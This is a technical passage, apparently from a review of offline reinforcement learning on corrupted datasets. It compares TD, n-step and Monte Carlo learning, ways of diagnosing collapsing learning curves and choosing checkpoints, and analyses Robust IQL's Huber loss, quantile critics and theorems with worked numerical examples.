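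On three of the same robotics tasks, with 1 billion transitions for each, one-step TD learning succeeded in 3% of runs in the maze, 19% on the 20-button puzzle and 13% on the 24-button puzzle. TRL succeeded in 79%, 97% and 51%, about as good as n-step learning with the best n for each task. Monte Carlo learning, which fits the recorded distances directly, without bootstrapping, succeeded in 79%, 47% and 37%. It beat one-step TD learning on all three tasks, which is further evidence that long chains of backups were a large part of the problem.

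Fewer rounds do not necessarily mean less error, however. Suppose that single steps are exact and every join makes the distance too long by ε. Each join adds ε to the combined errors of its two halves, so a two-step distance is off by ε, a four-step distance by 3ε, and an eight-step distance by 7ε. At 4,096 steps the error is 4,095ε, the same as after 4,095 one-step backups that each add ε. TRL's advantage must therefore have another source. Information arrives sooner, and TRL gives short segments more weight in training, which should limit the errors that later joins inherit most often.

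TRL also assumes that an action always has the same result. *GTRL* (Chowdhury, Chowdhury et al., 2026) shows that in a random environment, TRL learns the value of the luckiest route. In the paper's example, one action leads to either of two states with equal probability. The goal is one step from the first and ten steps from the second. With γ = 0.99, the joining rule gives a value of 0.980, equivalent to a distance of two steps. The true value is 0.938, or about 6.4 steps, and more data does not close the gap.

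They bring back the one-step target, which averages over the possible next states and also supplies a target when a state and goal never appear on the same trajectory. Joined segments still cover the long distances. Over 19 OGBench tasks, this combination had the highest average success rate of the methods they tested. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) also keeps one-step learning without relying on it to cover the whole distance. It repeatedly splits trajectories at their midpoints until only single steps remain, then trains on the short pieces before the long ones, so that the values of longer pieces are based on those of the single steps.

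### Would longer targets help with corrupted data?

Nobody appears to have tested n-step targets on corrupted data, so the following is reasoning, not evidence.

An n-step target uses one starting state, one action, one final state and n rewards, so only the number of rewards grows with n. If 30% of the rewards are wrong, the chance that all ten in a 10-step target are correct is under 3%. Under the benchmark's random rule, the standard deviation of the error in a single target rises from about 9.5 with one step to 29 with ten. In a table with one long chain of states, the error in the final value has a standard deviation of 67 in both cases, because the value is the sum of the same recorded rewards however the backups group them. With a neural network, the longer targets would be noisier but the network's own errors would pass through fewer backups, and it is hard to say which effect would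 be stronger.

False next states are more promising. Take again the robot that earns 1 per step forever, with 30% of its next states corrupted and γ = 0.99. As before, V is the value of a recorded state, with a true value of 100, and U is the value that the model assigns to a corrupted state. Longer targets skip the false next states in between, so the final value depends much less on U:

| n | V settles at |
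|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 + 0.97U |
| 10 | 26 + 0.74U |
| 25 | 49 + 0.51U |
| 50 | 69 + 0.31U |

If U is zero, V rises from about 3 with one-step targets to 49 with 25-step targets. When only the next states are wrong, the learner could use a simpler remedy and read each one from the record that follows, which would repair one-step targets as well.

Longer targets can also stop errors from growing. In the two-state example where the error grew by a factor of 1.188 per round, 10-step targets reduce the factor to 1.085. With 20-step targets it falls to 0.98, so the estimates converge.

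However, the benchmark's medium-replay data include many clumsy early attempts, so long segments would often contain poor actions. Park and colleagues' puzzle results with 1 million transitions also suggest that n-step targets can do worse than one-step targets when data are limited. A moderate n, perhaps 5 or 10, would be a sensible starting point. The obvious place to try this is Hopper with false next states, where IQL collapsed although every recorded reward was correct. If IQL's scores rose as n increased, that would support the idea that errors passing through many backups caused the collapse, but it would not prove it, because longer targets also give each false next state less weight.

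## What a learning curve can and cannot show

A learning curve plots test scores, whereas Yang and colleagues' postulate is about errors in the critic's values. Scores and errors can change independently. Suppose a robot chooses at every step between a right action that earns 1 and a wrong one that earns 0, and both lead to the same next state. At γ = 0.99, if the robot acts correctly afterwards, the right action is worth 100 and the wrong one 99. A critic that overestimates both by 50 still ranks them correctly, so a policy that follows it earns the maximum. If the critic instead underestimates only the right action, by 1.5, it ranks the wrong action higher, and a policy that follows it earns nothing.

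Neither a falling learning curve nor a flat one proves whether the Q error has grown. In IQL, for example, an overestimate that is the same everywhere doesn't affect the policy, because it cancels in the advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s).

### Rival explanations

Several other processes could make a curve fall. The critic may overvalue actions that are absent from the data. *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto and Gu, 2021) calls this extrapolation error. If the targets use such actions, the backup spreads the overestimates. Training can also shift the actor toward actions the critic overvalues, even if the critic doesn't change.

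After many gradient steps, a critic may overfit its dataset or lose feature rank. When it loses feature rank, the outputs of its last hidden layer vary in fewer independent directions, so the network can no longer distinguish some states and actions. Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021) note in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* that bootstrapped training can have this effect even in very large networks. Finally, using few test episodes and seeds makes any curve noisy.

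| Cause | Test return | Average Q of recorded actions | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors adding up through backups | Falls if the ranking of actions changes | Drifts from the true value, then levels off | Can stay small |
| Errors multiplying through backups | Often collapses | Grows without limit, up or down | Grows too |
| Overvalued unseen actions in the targets | Low or falling | Rises above any achievable return | Can stay small |
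| Actor exploiting critic errors | Falls as the actor leaves the data | Unchanged if the targets ignore the actor | Unchanged if the targets ignore the actor |
| Overfitting (in CQL) | Rises, then falls | Rises, then falls | Low |
| Loss of feature rank | Levels off too low | Doesn't fall | High |
| Too few episodes or seeds | Jumps without a lasting trend | No matching change | No matching change |

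These are tendencies, and some of the rows overlap. Accumulated errors and overvalued unseen actions can both leave a critic with badly wrong values and a small TD error. The causes can also reinforce each other. If a network gives a state and its successor nearly the same features, updating the value estimate for one also changes the estimate for the other, which makes the self-excitation that Yue and colleagues describe more likely.

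### Changing the actor and keeping the critic

An experiment in an appendix to the Robust IQL paper separates two of these causes better than the learning curves do. Yang and colleagues wanted to know which part of IQL makes it robust. They corrupted all four entries on Hopper and Walker2d, choosing 10% of the transitions independently for each entry, which leaves about 66% of transitions intact. They then compared four versions of the algorithm:

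| Version | Value of the next state in the target | Actor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, τ = 0.7 | Expectile V(s′) | Weighted imitation | Best of the four |
| IQL, τ = 0.5 | Mean V(s′) | Weighted imitation | Lower |
| IQL without expectile | Q(s′, π(s′)) | Weighted imitation | Lower |
| Expectile critic with Q-gradient | Expectile V(s′) | Maximizes Q(s, π(s)) | Nearly zero, far below BC |

IQL trains its critic without using the policy, so changing the actor doesn't affect the critic's training. Apart from chance differences between runs, the best and worst versions have the same Q-function and the same accumulated errors, so greater backup error can't explain why one works and the other fails.

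The two actors can respond differently to a wrong value. Suppose the data for some state contain the actions −0.2, 0 and 0.3, with estimated values of 4, 5 and 4.5. At β = 3, weighted imitation gives them relative weights of 0.05, 1 and 0.22, so a deterministic policy outputs their weighted average, about 0.04. If corruption raises the estimate for −0.2 from 4 to 6, the output moves to about −0.19, which is close to the worst recorded action but still close to an action in the data. An actor that follows the gradient of Q isn't held near the recorded actions. If the estimates slope upward beyond 0.3, it can keep going to the edge of the allowed range, where the critic has no training examples.

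Yang and colleagues conclude that IQL's robustness comes mainly from supervised policy learning, and less from expectile regression. The result supports that, but backups may still have contributed to the Q-gradient version's collapse by producing or enlarging the errors its actor exploits. The comparison was also run only on corrupted data, so it lacks a clean-data control. IQL trains Q only on recorded actions, so its estimates for other actions are guesses even when the data are accurate. If the Q-gradient version also fails on clean data, its collapse is only weak evidence about the effects of corruption.

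A run can collapse even without a Q-gradient actor. SQL also learns its policy by weighted imitation, but it finished near zero on Walker2d with randomly corrupted states. On Hopper, wrong values alone were enough to make IQL fail. A failure in either policy learning or value learning can ruin a run, and the learning curve may look much the same in both cases.

BC's small loss fits either explanation, because BC has neither a backup nor an actor that seeks high Q-values. A comparison that removed only one of these would be more informative. IQL keeps the backup but removes the Q-seeking actor. The opposite combination would be a Q-gradient actor with a critic fitted directly to the recorded returns, without bootstrapping. If that version also collapsed on corrupted data, a collapse would not require backups.

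### Unstable policies from identical targets

Researchers suspected the policy improvement step long before the corrupted-data benchmark. *Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that an algorithm can end with an almost optimal policy or an arbitrarily bad one, depending on the batch of training samples. Most authors blamed this variation on value estimation, which lacks convergence guarantees on such data. The paper instead investigates greedy policy improvement, the step that switches to the action with the highest estimated value. When two estimates are nearly equal, a tiny change in them can reverse that choice.

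*Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) reports a more direct test. The researchers computed targets from the true transition and reward equations, so neither the data nor a learned model of the environment introduced error. Performance still varied sharply between iterations, with a successful policy in iteration 18 and a bad one in iteration 19. They then saved the targets from each iteration and trained 100 new networks on them, each with a different random seed. In nearly all of the first 20 iterations, the resulting policies had widely different average returns. Neither training error nor validation error correlated with how well a policy performed.

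All 100 networks learned from the same targets, so accumulated errors in the targets can't explain the differences among the networks. Small variations in how the networks fitted those targets were enough to produce these differences. A learning curve can therefore swing from one test to the next even if value error hasn't grown between them. The researchers suspect that the targets are poorly suited to finding a better policy. If so, the backup may still play a role, but not the one Yang and colleagues postulate.

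One response is to stop alternating between policy evaluation and policy improvement. Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, tested an offline algorithm that performs policy evaluation only once. They expected it to be a weak baseline, but it was competitive on part of the D4RL benchmark and sometimes matched the best methods. This suggests that repeated improvement added instability for little benefit on those tasks. The result is weaker evidence about backups, because a single evaluation can involve many of them.

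### How much do clean curves move?

To judge whether corruption made a learning curve unstable, we need to know how stable such curves are without it. In 2021, Fujimoto and Gu examined this for offline algorithms, including their own TD3+BC, trained on the ordinary D4RL datasets.

"A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning" measured instability in two ways. It compared the worst of ten test episodes with their average at the last evaluation of each run, and the worst of the last ten evaluations with their average. Policies trained online with TD3 varied little by either measure. All the offline algorithms varied a lot, so a policy with a good average could still do badly in some episodes, and the final score could depend on exactly when training stopped.

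TD3+BC trains a deterministic policy, so random action choices don't explain the variation. Fujimoto and Gu hypothesize that the policy generalizes poorly to states missing from the data because it never acts in the environment during training, and they compare this with the same weakness in BC. They did not test this hypothesis, but it could explain the variation without accumulated value error.

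Sampling noise adds to any real instability in a learning curve. A policy that scores 90 in four-fifths of episodes and 10 in the rest, when it falls over, has a true average of 74 and a standard deviation of 32 per episode. The standard error is about 10 for an average over ten episodes, and about 5 for an average over four such runs. Yang and colleagues used ten episodes and four seeds, so with policies like this one their curves could easily move by 5 or 10 points between tests even if the policies stayed the same.

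However, noise is a poor explanation for the worst results, because the chance that this policy falls over in all ten episodes is about one in 10 million. When a score drops to zero and stays there, the policy has changed. Only small dips need to be compared with a clean curve.

### Diagnosing a run from its Q-values

A benchmark can run test episodes in a simulator, but someone training a real robot offline may be unable to run them and so have no learning curve. In 2021, Kumar and colleagues proposed a way to diagnose CQL runs from quantities available without test episodes. They consider a run overfitted if its average Q-value over the dataset rises and then falls and its training loss is low. With too little data, CQL's penalty can push the estimates for the policy's actions extremely low, and backups then carry these low values into the estimates for recorded actions. The recorded actions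 end up with the highest Q-values in most states, so the policy drifts back towards the behavior in the data and improves on it little or not at all.

Their rule is to use the last checkpoint at the peak of the average Q, or the next one if the actor learns more slowly than the critic. In simulated grasping tasks with 50 to 10,000 recorded trajectories, the average Q rose and then fell on the smaller datasets, and the rule picked policies close to the best of the run. On a real WidowX robot arm with 200 trajectories, the rule picked the checkpoint at epoch 50, which succeeded in seven of nine trials. Success fell to four of nine at epochs 75 and 100, and to two of nine at epoch 200. With so few trials, two equally good checkpoints would differ by as much as those at epochs 50 and 200 about 6% of the time, so the decline is likely but not certain. With a regularizer that limits how much information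 the critic's features carry, the average Q no longer fell, and the policy succeeded in seven or eight of nine trials from epoch 75 onwards.

When a model underfits, by contrast, the average Q doesn't fall, and the TD error or CQL's penalty stays high. In a simulated task with 10 or more kinds of object, the TD error was between 1 and 2. Kumar and colleagues multiplied it by the horizon of 30 steps to estimate a Q error of 30 to 60, although true values in the task could differ by at most 30. Like the ε/(1 − γ) bound, this estimate is a worst case. On two tasks with a real Sawyer arm, ordinary CQL showed these signs of underfitting and failed all 24 trials. With a larger policy network, CQL had a lower TD error and succeeded in 17 of 24.

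Their rule might mislead on corrupted data. They read a falling average Q as a sign of overfitting, but IQL's estimates on Hopper also fell when the data contained false next states and the algorithm took the minimum over two critics. Stopping at the peak might still recover a good policy in such a run, but the usual remedy for overfitting would not address the cause. They designed the signs for CQL and adapted them to one other algorithm, so there is no reason to expect the thresholds to apply to IQL.

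### The best checkpoint hides a collapse

Researchers must also choose which point of the curve to report. Suppose one method scores 10, 55, 80, 40 and 5 at five evenly spaced tests, and another scores 10, 40, 60, 60 and 60. The first method wins 80 to 60 if we compare their best checkpoints, but loses 5 to 60 if we compare their final policies. A table of best scores would not show that the first method had collapsed.

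Picking the best score also overstates a policy's performance when tests are noisy. If a policy's true score stays at 60 and each test has a standard error of 10, the highest of 100 independent tests will average about 85. Testing the chosen checkpoint again on new episodes removes this bias, but it doesn't reveal the collapse. Yang and colleagues list scores from the end of training, which is why their tables show so many failures. But a final score depends on when training stops, as Fujimoto and Gu found.

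Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much the choice matters. They trained PPO (proximal policy optimization), an online actor-critic method, on seven control tasks with 30 seeds each. They estimated the true return of each policy along the way from 500 fixed starting states. They also defined a measure of how far a run has fallen from its peak:

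degradation = (best − current) / (best − min(current, average so far))

If a run peaked at 80, has averaged 50 and now scores 65, it has lost 15 of the 30 points between its peak and its average, so its degradation is 0.5. Degradation is 0 when the current policy is the best so far, and 1 when the score has dropped to the run's average or below. Median degradation ranged from 0.02 on a lunar-landing task to 0.44 on Walker2d.

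They compared the last policy with the one that scored best in regular validation tests of five episodes, which added about 20% overhead to training. Excluding ties, the policy chosen by validation was better in 66% of comparisons when degradation was below 0.25, in 95% when it was between 0.25 and 0.75, and in all comparisons when it was above 0.75. Choosing a policy by its returns in training episodes gave results similar to taking the last policy.

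PPO collects new data with its current policy, and nobody had corrupted it, so curves that rise and fall are common even without a fixed dataset or false records, two of the suspected causes. PPO also trains a critic, so value errors may still have contributed to the falls. The degradation measure would be useful for the corrupted-data benchmark, because Yang and colleagues describe the falls there only in words.

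Validation needs episodes in the real environment, which offline training by definition lacks. When a few are available, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a way to allocate them. Its method treats each trained policy as a candidate, forecasts its progress from the tests so far, and selects either further testing or continued training of one candidate. This method made better use of the episodes than committing to one policy at the start or dividing them equally. Checkpoints from a single run could also serve as candidates.

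### An experiment that would decide

To test the postulate, an experimenter would have to record value errors throughout training and vary the suspected causes one at a time. Hopper with false next states, where IQL collapsed, is the natural place to start.

The program would save the critic and the actor every 50,000 steps, which gives 60 checkpoints in a run of 3 million. At each checkpoint, the experimenter would compare the critic's estimates for a fixed set of states and actions with a reference. For EDAC and CQL, the reference would be the current actor's discounted returns in the simulator. IQL's critic doesn't estimate the value of its actor, so a critic trained on the clean dataset with the same settings could serve as an imperfect reference. The experimenter should also record how often the critic ranks pairs of actions correctly, because a large error that preserves the ranking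 does no harm.

Each run on a corrupted dataset would be paired with a run on the clean version, using the same seed. The experimenter could sort the states in the corrupted dataset by how many steps they come before a false record, to see whether errors reach the nearest states first.

One way to change the number of backups is to use n-step targets, although these also bring in more recorded rewards and later actions. Another is to keep the 3 million gradient steps but divide them into K rounds, holding the targets fixed within each round. If the estimates start near zero, the correct value after K rounds is the return over K steps, so the experimenter would have to measure errors against that instead of the full return. Because each method changes something besides the number of backups, the result would be more convincing if both gave the same answer.

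With IQL, the experimenter can keep the same saved critics and train actors by plain imitation, weighted imitation and a Q-gradient. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a fourth option, in which a frozen behavior-cloned model generates N actions and the policy takes the one with the highest critic estimate. With N = 1, the critic has no influence. If the proposed actions are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation σ, the upward bias of the maximum grows from 0.56σ with two proposals to about 1.5σ with ten and 2.5σ with 100. N therefore controls how strongly the policy exploits critic errors, without retraining. Picking one of the N proposals at random serves as a control.

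The postulate would pass if the Q error grew and spread backwards before the scores fell, if fewer backups reduced both the error and the fall, and if the scores also fell with weighted imitation. The main fault would lie in policy learning if the scores fell while the Q error and the rankings stayed steady, or if they fell only with the Q-gradient actor. To check for the instability described in *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?*, the experimenter could save the critic's targets just before and just after a fall, then retrain the critic on each set with several seeds. If the scores varied widely across seeds at both points, that would suggest the fall was partly due to chance.

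The experiment would take a moderate amount of compute. Yang and colleagues report 8.7 seconds per 1,000 steps for IQL on Hopper, or about seven hours for a full run. Testing clean data and four kinds of corruption, with three settings for the number of backups and ten seeds each, would require 150 critics. Training them would take about 45 days on one such machine, or less than a week on eight. The extra actors and simulator tests would add to the running time, but they can all use the same saved critics.

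## Robust IQL: limiting the error in each backup

Yang and colleagues did not measure value errors throughout training, but they did look for what goes wrong in IQL's targets when next states are false, and they built Robust IQL (RIQL) to fix it. RIQL still learns by Bellman backups, so its success would mean that a bootstrapping method can work on corrupted data if each backup passes on less error.

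### Heavy-tailed targets

A distribution has heavy tails if extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation. The usual measure is kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A Gaussian has a kurtosis of 3. If half the targets lie 1 above the mean and half lie 1 below, the kurtosis is 1. Moving two in every hundred out to a distance of 10, one on each side, raises it to about 23.

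False next states raised the kurtosis of IQL's targets well above its level with clean data or false rewards, on both Hopper and Walker2d. The scale of Yang and colleagues' plot ends at 6, the kurtosis of a two-sided exponential distribution, so the tails are heavy but not extremely heavy. (The paper's formula for kurtosis squares each term before summing, rather than squaring the sum. Taken literally, it would give 2,048, the number of samples, for any data. The plotted values are far lower, so this looks like a misprint.)

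Kurtosis does not measure width, however, since multiplying every target by ten leaves it unchanged, and width may matter more here. The scale on the histogram of Hopper's targets runs from 1,000 below the mean to 1,000 above it. A good Hopper policy earns a little over 3 per step, which gives a discounted return of about 330 at γ = 0.99, so correct targets could not differ by anywhere near 2,000.

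Across the six datasets (two robots, each with clean data, false rewards or false next states), heavier-tailed targets generally went with lower returns. But the collapse of IQL's values on Hopper may have produced some of the extreme targets. A better test is to limit the influence of extreme targets and see whether returns recover. When Yang and colleagues did this by changing only IQL's loss for Q, returns improved markedly for both robots on the datasets with false next states.

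### How the minimum drags values down

In most of the corrupted settings on Hopper and Walker2d, IQL did notably better using the lower of two Q-values than using a single Q-function. Yang and colleagues explain that the two estimates tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so taking the minimum lowers the estimated value of those records and their influence on the policy.

The exception was false next states, where the single-Q version did better. Ordinary IQL's average Q collapses on Hopper, and the plot's scale reaches down to −4,000, a value that would mean losing 40 points at every step forever. The single-Q version didn't do very well either, as the scale for returns ends at 1,500. The two plots are hard to match step by step because one spans 3,000 epochs and the other 30,000, although both presumably cover the same run.

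A simple calculation shows how the minimum could do this. Take the robot that earns 1 per step forever, with one recorded action in each state, and suppose that the two estimates have independent errors with standard deviation σ. The minimum subtracts 0.56σ per backup, so the value settles at

V = 100 × (1 − 0.56σ)

This is already negative at σ = 2, but reaching −4,000 would take a σ of about 73. A constant σ that large seems unlikely, but much less disagreement is enough if σ grows with the size of the values. Once V is well below zero, a σ of just 1.8% of its size means that each round lowers V by more than discounting raises it, and V falls without limit. Errors would then be amplified as well as accumulated. Nobody measured σ, so the calculation shows only that this loop is possible. It fits the finding that the collapse needs both the minimum and the influence of extreme targets, since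 removing either one improved the returns.

### The algorithm

RIQL makes three changes to IQL. Before training, it normalizes the states. In each training step, it then makes these updates:

1. V moves towards the τ-expectile of Q_α(s, a), where Q_α is a chosen quantile of the estimates from K Q-functions.
2. Each Q-function moves towards the target r + γV(s′) under a Huber loss, which limits the pull of large errors.
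3. The policy imitates the recorded actions, with weights of exp(β(Q_α(s, a) − V(s))).

The policy is deterministic, so the third update minimizes the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, multiplied by the weight. RIQL keeps IQL's values of τ = 0.7 and β = 3. The changes raise the time for 1,000 steps only from 8.7 to 9.2 seconds, while EDAC takes 14.1 seconds and CQL takes 22.8.

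Normalization subtracts each coordinate's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Because s and s′ can be corrupted separately, RIQL calculates both statistics over all recorded states and next states together. Fujimoto and Gu found that normalization made little difference to offline learning on clean data, but it improved IQL in most of the corrupted settings. Yang and colleagues suggest that it keeps coordinates with large values from having too much influence. The benchmark's noise is proportional to each coordinate's standard deviation, so without normalization the coordinates that vary most have the largest errors, which can outweigh the network's other inputs.

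### What the Huber loss does to one error

The Huber loss is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. If x is the TD error, RIQL's version is

x²/(2δ) if |x| ≤ δ, and |x| − δ/2 otherwise

The slope of the loss determines how hard a record pulls on the estimate. For δ = 1 and two errors, one small and one large:

| TD error | Squared loss | Slope | Huber loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
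| 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 200 | 99.5 | 1 |

The large error produces a gradient 200 times as large as the small error's under the squared loss, but only twice as large under the Huber loss. With the Huber loss, an error of 1,000 would produce no larger a gradient than an error of 100.

When several records of the same state and action have different targets, minimizing the squared loss gives the mean of the targets, and minimizing the Huber loss with a small δ gives a value close to the median. For example, if seven records have a target of 100 and three false ones have a target of 0, the squared loss gives 70 and the Huber loss with δ = 1 gives 99.6.

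The small remaining error still accumulates. Return to the robot that earns 1 per step forever, with many records for every state, and suppose that 30% of its next states are false and have a value of 0. The squared loss gave a value of 3.3 instead of 100. With the Huber loss, each backup comes out 0.43δ too low, as long as the false targets lie further than δ from the estimate. A hundredfold accumulation turns this into an error of 43δ:

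| Loss for Q | V settles at |
|---|---|
| Squared | 3.3 |
| Huber, δ = 3 | 3.3 |
| Huber, δ = 1 | 57 |
| Huber, δ = 0.1 | 96 |
| True value | 100 |

At δ = 3 the loss gives no protection, because the estimate falls until the false targets are within 3 of it, and from then on the loss is purely quadratic. A threshold can therefore be too large for a reward of 1 per step even if it is small compared with values of 100.

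The protection also fails if most of a state's records are false. At a 30% corruption rate, this is unlikely when there are many records, but with three, the chance that at least two are false is 22%. In the benchmark, the closest thing to repeated records is a group of similar states that the network treats alike.

### Which way δ works

Yang and colleagues contradict their own formula in an appendix. They write that as the threshold δ approaches 0, the boundary between the two parts moves far from the origin, so the loss becomes similar to the squared loss, and that a larger δ makes it more like the absolute error. But the formula puts the boundary at |x| = δ, so almost every error falls in the linear part when δ is small and in the quadratic part when δ is large.

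The formula defines δ in the paper, but two results suggest that the program may use a different convention. In experiments with all four entries corrupted, δ = 0.1 gave the scores closest to IQL's, although by the formula it should be the setting least like IQL's squared loss. With random corruption, the chosen δ was 0.1 for false states on all three robots, and 1 or 3 for false rewards. By the formula, these choices give the most protection from extreme targets when the targets are correct and the least when they are wrong. Both results would make sense if the program placed the boundary at something like 1/δ.

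They are not proof, because a loss close to the absolute error can also score badly because it converges slowly. Anyone who wants to reuse the tuned values should check the loss function in the code Yang and colleagues published, which builds on CORL, an open-source library of offline algorithms. The formula and a boundary of 1/δ agree at δ = 1.

### A quantile in place of the minimum

To find Q_α, RIQL sorts the K estimates and takes the value at position α(K − 1) + 1, interpolating between neighbors if necessary. For example, suppose five Q-functions give 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10. The minimum is 2, the 0.1-quantile is 3.6, the 0.25-quantile is 6, and the 0.5-quantile, or median, is 8. With K = 2 and α = 0, Q_α is the minimum of two estimates, as in IQL.

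Yang and colleagues found that the gap between the average estimate and the quantile was larger for corrupted records than for clean ones. This gap acts as a penalty that lowers both the record's contribution to V and the action's weight in imitation. At β = 3, an extra penalty of 0.5 cuts that weight to about 22% of its former size if V stays the same. EDAC and MSG use disagreement between critics to penalize unseen actions, whereas RIQL uses it to penalize doubtful records. But RIQL's K Q-functions all train on the same target, so their disagreement reflects differences in how they fit the target more than doubt about V(s′).

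A quantile sounds gentler than a minimum, but it depends on the settings. If the estimates have independent Gaussian errors, the average penalties are:

| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.25 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K = 3 | 0.68σ | 0.42σ | 0 |
| K = 5 | 0.90σ | 0.50σ | 0 |

IQL takes the minimum of two Q-values, which subtracts 0.56σ on average. In nine of the 24 main settings, Yang and colleagues chose K = 5 and α = 0.1, which gives a larger penalty than IQL's for the same σ. They chose the median, which has no penalty on average, in only two settings, Hopper with random and with adversarial next states. Corrupted next states were the reason for introducing the quantile, but in these two settings it worked best without pessimism.

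### Removing one part at a time

Yang and colleagues tested each component by removing it. With all four entries corrupted at a rate of 20% each, removing any one of the three lowered the average return on Hopper and Walker2d, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. They then repeated the test with one kind of corruption at a time:

| Component | Most useful against | Less useful against |
|---|---|---|
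| Normalization | All four kinds | – |
| Huber loss | False rewards and next states | False states and actions |
| Quantile | False states and actions | False rewards and next states |

The Huber result is what the structure of a backup would suggest, since only false rewards and next states enter the target directly.

The quantile result is more surprising, because Yang and colleagues replaced the minimum in response to the collapse under false next states. The version without the quantile used IQL's minimum again but kept the Huber loss. The minimum apparently does much less harm once the Huber loss limits the influence of extreme targets, perhaps because the Q-functions then disagree less. Yang and colleagues reported returns for these versions, not value errors, so it is unclear how much the Huber loss reduced the errors that reach other states.

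They also note that earlier researchers found the Huber loss no better than the squared loss on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. Together with the normalization result, this suggests that RIQL's changes help because the data are corrupted, not because they improve value learning in general.

RIQL still has weak points. When the rate of random corruption varied on Walker2d, false states were the hardest kind for it to handle, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the extra distribution shift. On the same robot, doubling the scale of adversarial changes to the actions cut its score from 66.1 to 7.9. Neither result is surprising, because RIQL imitates the recorded actions, and correct values can't restore the original state or action. *Uncertainty-based Offline Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for Robustness under Diverse Data Corruptions* notes that existing methods still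 struggle when all four entries may be wrong. Xu and colleagues report that a sequence model gets better results than prior methods.

### Choosing the settings without a simulator

Yang and colleagues tuned K, α and δ separately for each robot and kind of corruption, and chose nine different combinations across the 12 settings with random corruption. Someone with a real corrupted dataset would not know which entries are wrong, and could not run 24 candidate policies in an undamaged simulator to find the best.

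The tuning also inflates RIQL's scores if the same runs were used to choose the settings and to report the results. RIQL's reported spread on Hopper with random next states is 8.1, so the standard error of an average over four seeds is about 4. If all 24 combinations were equally good, the best would appear about 8 points better than it is. That is small compared with RIQL's 50-point lead over IQL in this setting, but about half its average lead of 16 points.

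One answer is to fix the settings in advance. Sensible defaults are K = 5, α = 0.1 and δ = 1, which gave the best or nearly the best results in the experiments with all four entries corrupted. These defaults still come from tests in a clean simulator, though on robots other than the reader's own. They are also risky when only the next states are wrong. Yang and colleagues advise a slightly larger α in that case, such as 0.25, and they needed 0.5 on Hopper. Another option is to use a Gaussian policy instead of a deterministic one. They found that this made RIQL more stable and less dependent on tuning, but somewhat worse on average at higher corruption rates.

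We can rule out some settings from their learned values, without running any test episodes. If a task never gives a reward below 0, no true value can be negative, so a run whose average Q falls to −1,000 has failed whatever its policy does. For any task, true values must lie between the lowest and highest possible rewards, each divided by 1 − γ. These limits should come from knowledge of the task, since the recorded rewards may be false. This check would catch a collapse like IQL's on Hopper, but it can't rank two settings with plausible values.

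### What the theorems cover

Yang and colleagues prove two results. Theorem 3 is about ordinary IQL and compares the policy it would learn from clean data with the one it learns from corrupted data. The difference in value is at most an imitation error, which normally shrinks as the dataset grows, plus a corruption term:

2R/(1 − γ)² · √(Mζ/N)

R is the largest possible reward, N is the number of records, and ζ is the total corruption level. M measures how well the data cover the states and actions that matter, and is at least 1. If ζ grows more slowly than N, the term goes to zero. It would not go to zero in the benchmark, because corrupting 30% of every dataset makes ζ grow in proportion to N.

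The term is also large. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, it is at least 20,000 × √(ζ/N), while the values of any two policies differ by at most 100. The definition of ζ takes the worst case over all possible value functions, including ones that jump between neighboring states. In a deterministic simulator, any false next state therefore adds about 200 to ζ, however small the change. The bound is useful only if fewer than about one record in 8 million has a false next state.

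Under this definition, ζ depends only on the data, not on the values that IQL learns, so extreme targets that develop during training can't change it. This also weakens the link that Yang and colleagues draw between the theorem and heavy tails when they write that heavy-tailed targets substantially increase ζ.

More importantly for the postulate, the theorem assumes that IQL has already found the optimal value function, which excludes errors that build up in the values. The theorem covers only how much corruption can mislead the policy through the weights and the recorded actions. Yang and colleagues justify the assumption with an argument that applies to infinite data and τ approaching 1, but their experiments use τ = 0.7.

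Lemma 5 is about the Huber loss. It holds V fixed and considers a single regression of Q on the targets, with one table entry for each state and action. The noise in the targets may be so heavy-tailed that its variance is infinite, but its mean must be zero. The largest error in Q then shrinks at a rate of

N^(−min(ν/(1+ν), 1/2))

where the noise has a finite moment of order 1 + ν. For ν of 1 or more, cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as much data. For ν = 0.5, it takes 1,000 times as much. (As printed, the assumption requires a zero mean even after fixing s, a and s′. With correct rewards that would leave no noise at all, so the condition should presumably fix only s and a.)

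The lemma assumes zero-mean noise, which excludes the one-sided errors of adversarial next states. This assumption also makes the lemma a poor explanation of why the Huber loss works. Suppose that an action leads to a value of 100 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest. The noise around the correct answer, 60, has mean zero, but with δ fixed at 1 the Huber loss gives 99.3 however many records there are. To recover the mean, δ must grow with the dataset, and the theorem behind the lemma accordingly requires a "proper" δ, but RIQL keeps δ fixed. RIQL protects against one-sided corruption by ignoring a minority of low targets, which helps when those targets are false but is dangerous when they record real falls. The benchmark does not test for this danger because its simulated robots move deterministically.

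Neither result bounds the error that accumulates over repeated backups. Such a bound could be derived for a tabular value function. If every regression had an error of at most ε, the expectile could not enlarge it, and the total error would stay below ε/(1 − γ), which is 100ε for γ = 0.99. But the zero-mean condition would have to hold for every V that arises during training, and a neural network could still amplify errors between states.

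## Down-weighting doubtful data and seeking flatter solutions

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) had already bounded the errors that build up over repeated backups, though for a simpler kind of learner. In its setting, an adversary inspects a finished dataset of N records and replaces any εN of them with arbitrary ones. Episodes last H steps without discounting, and the expected reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Both rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features. The tabular setting is the special case with one feature per state-action pair.

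### What a small share of false records can do

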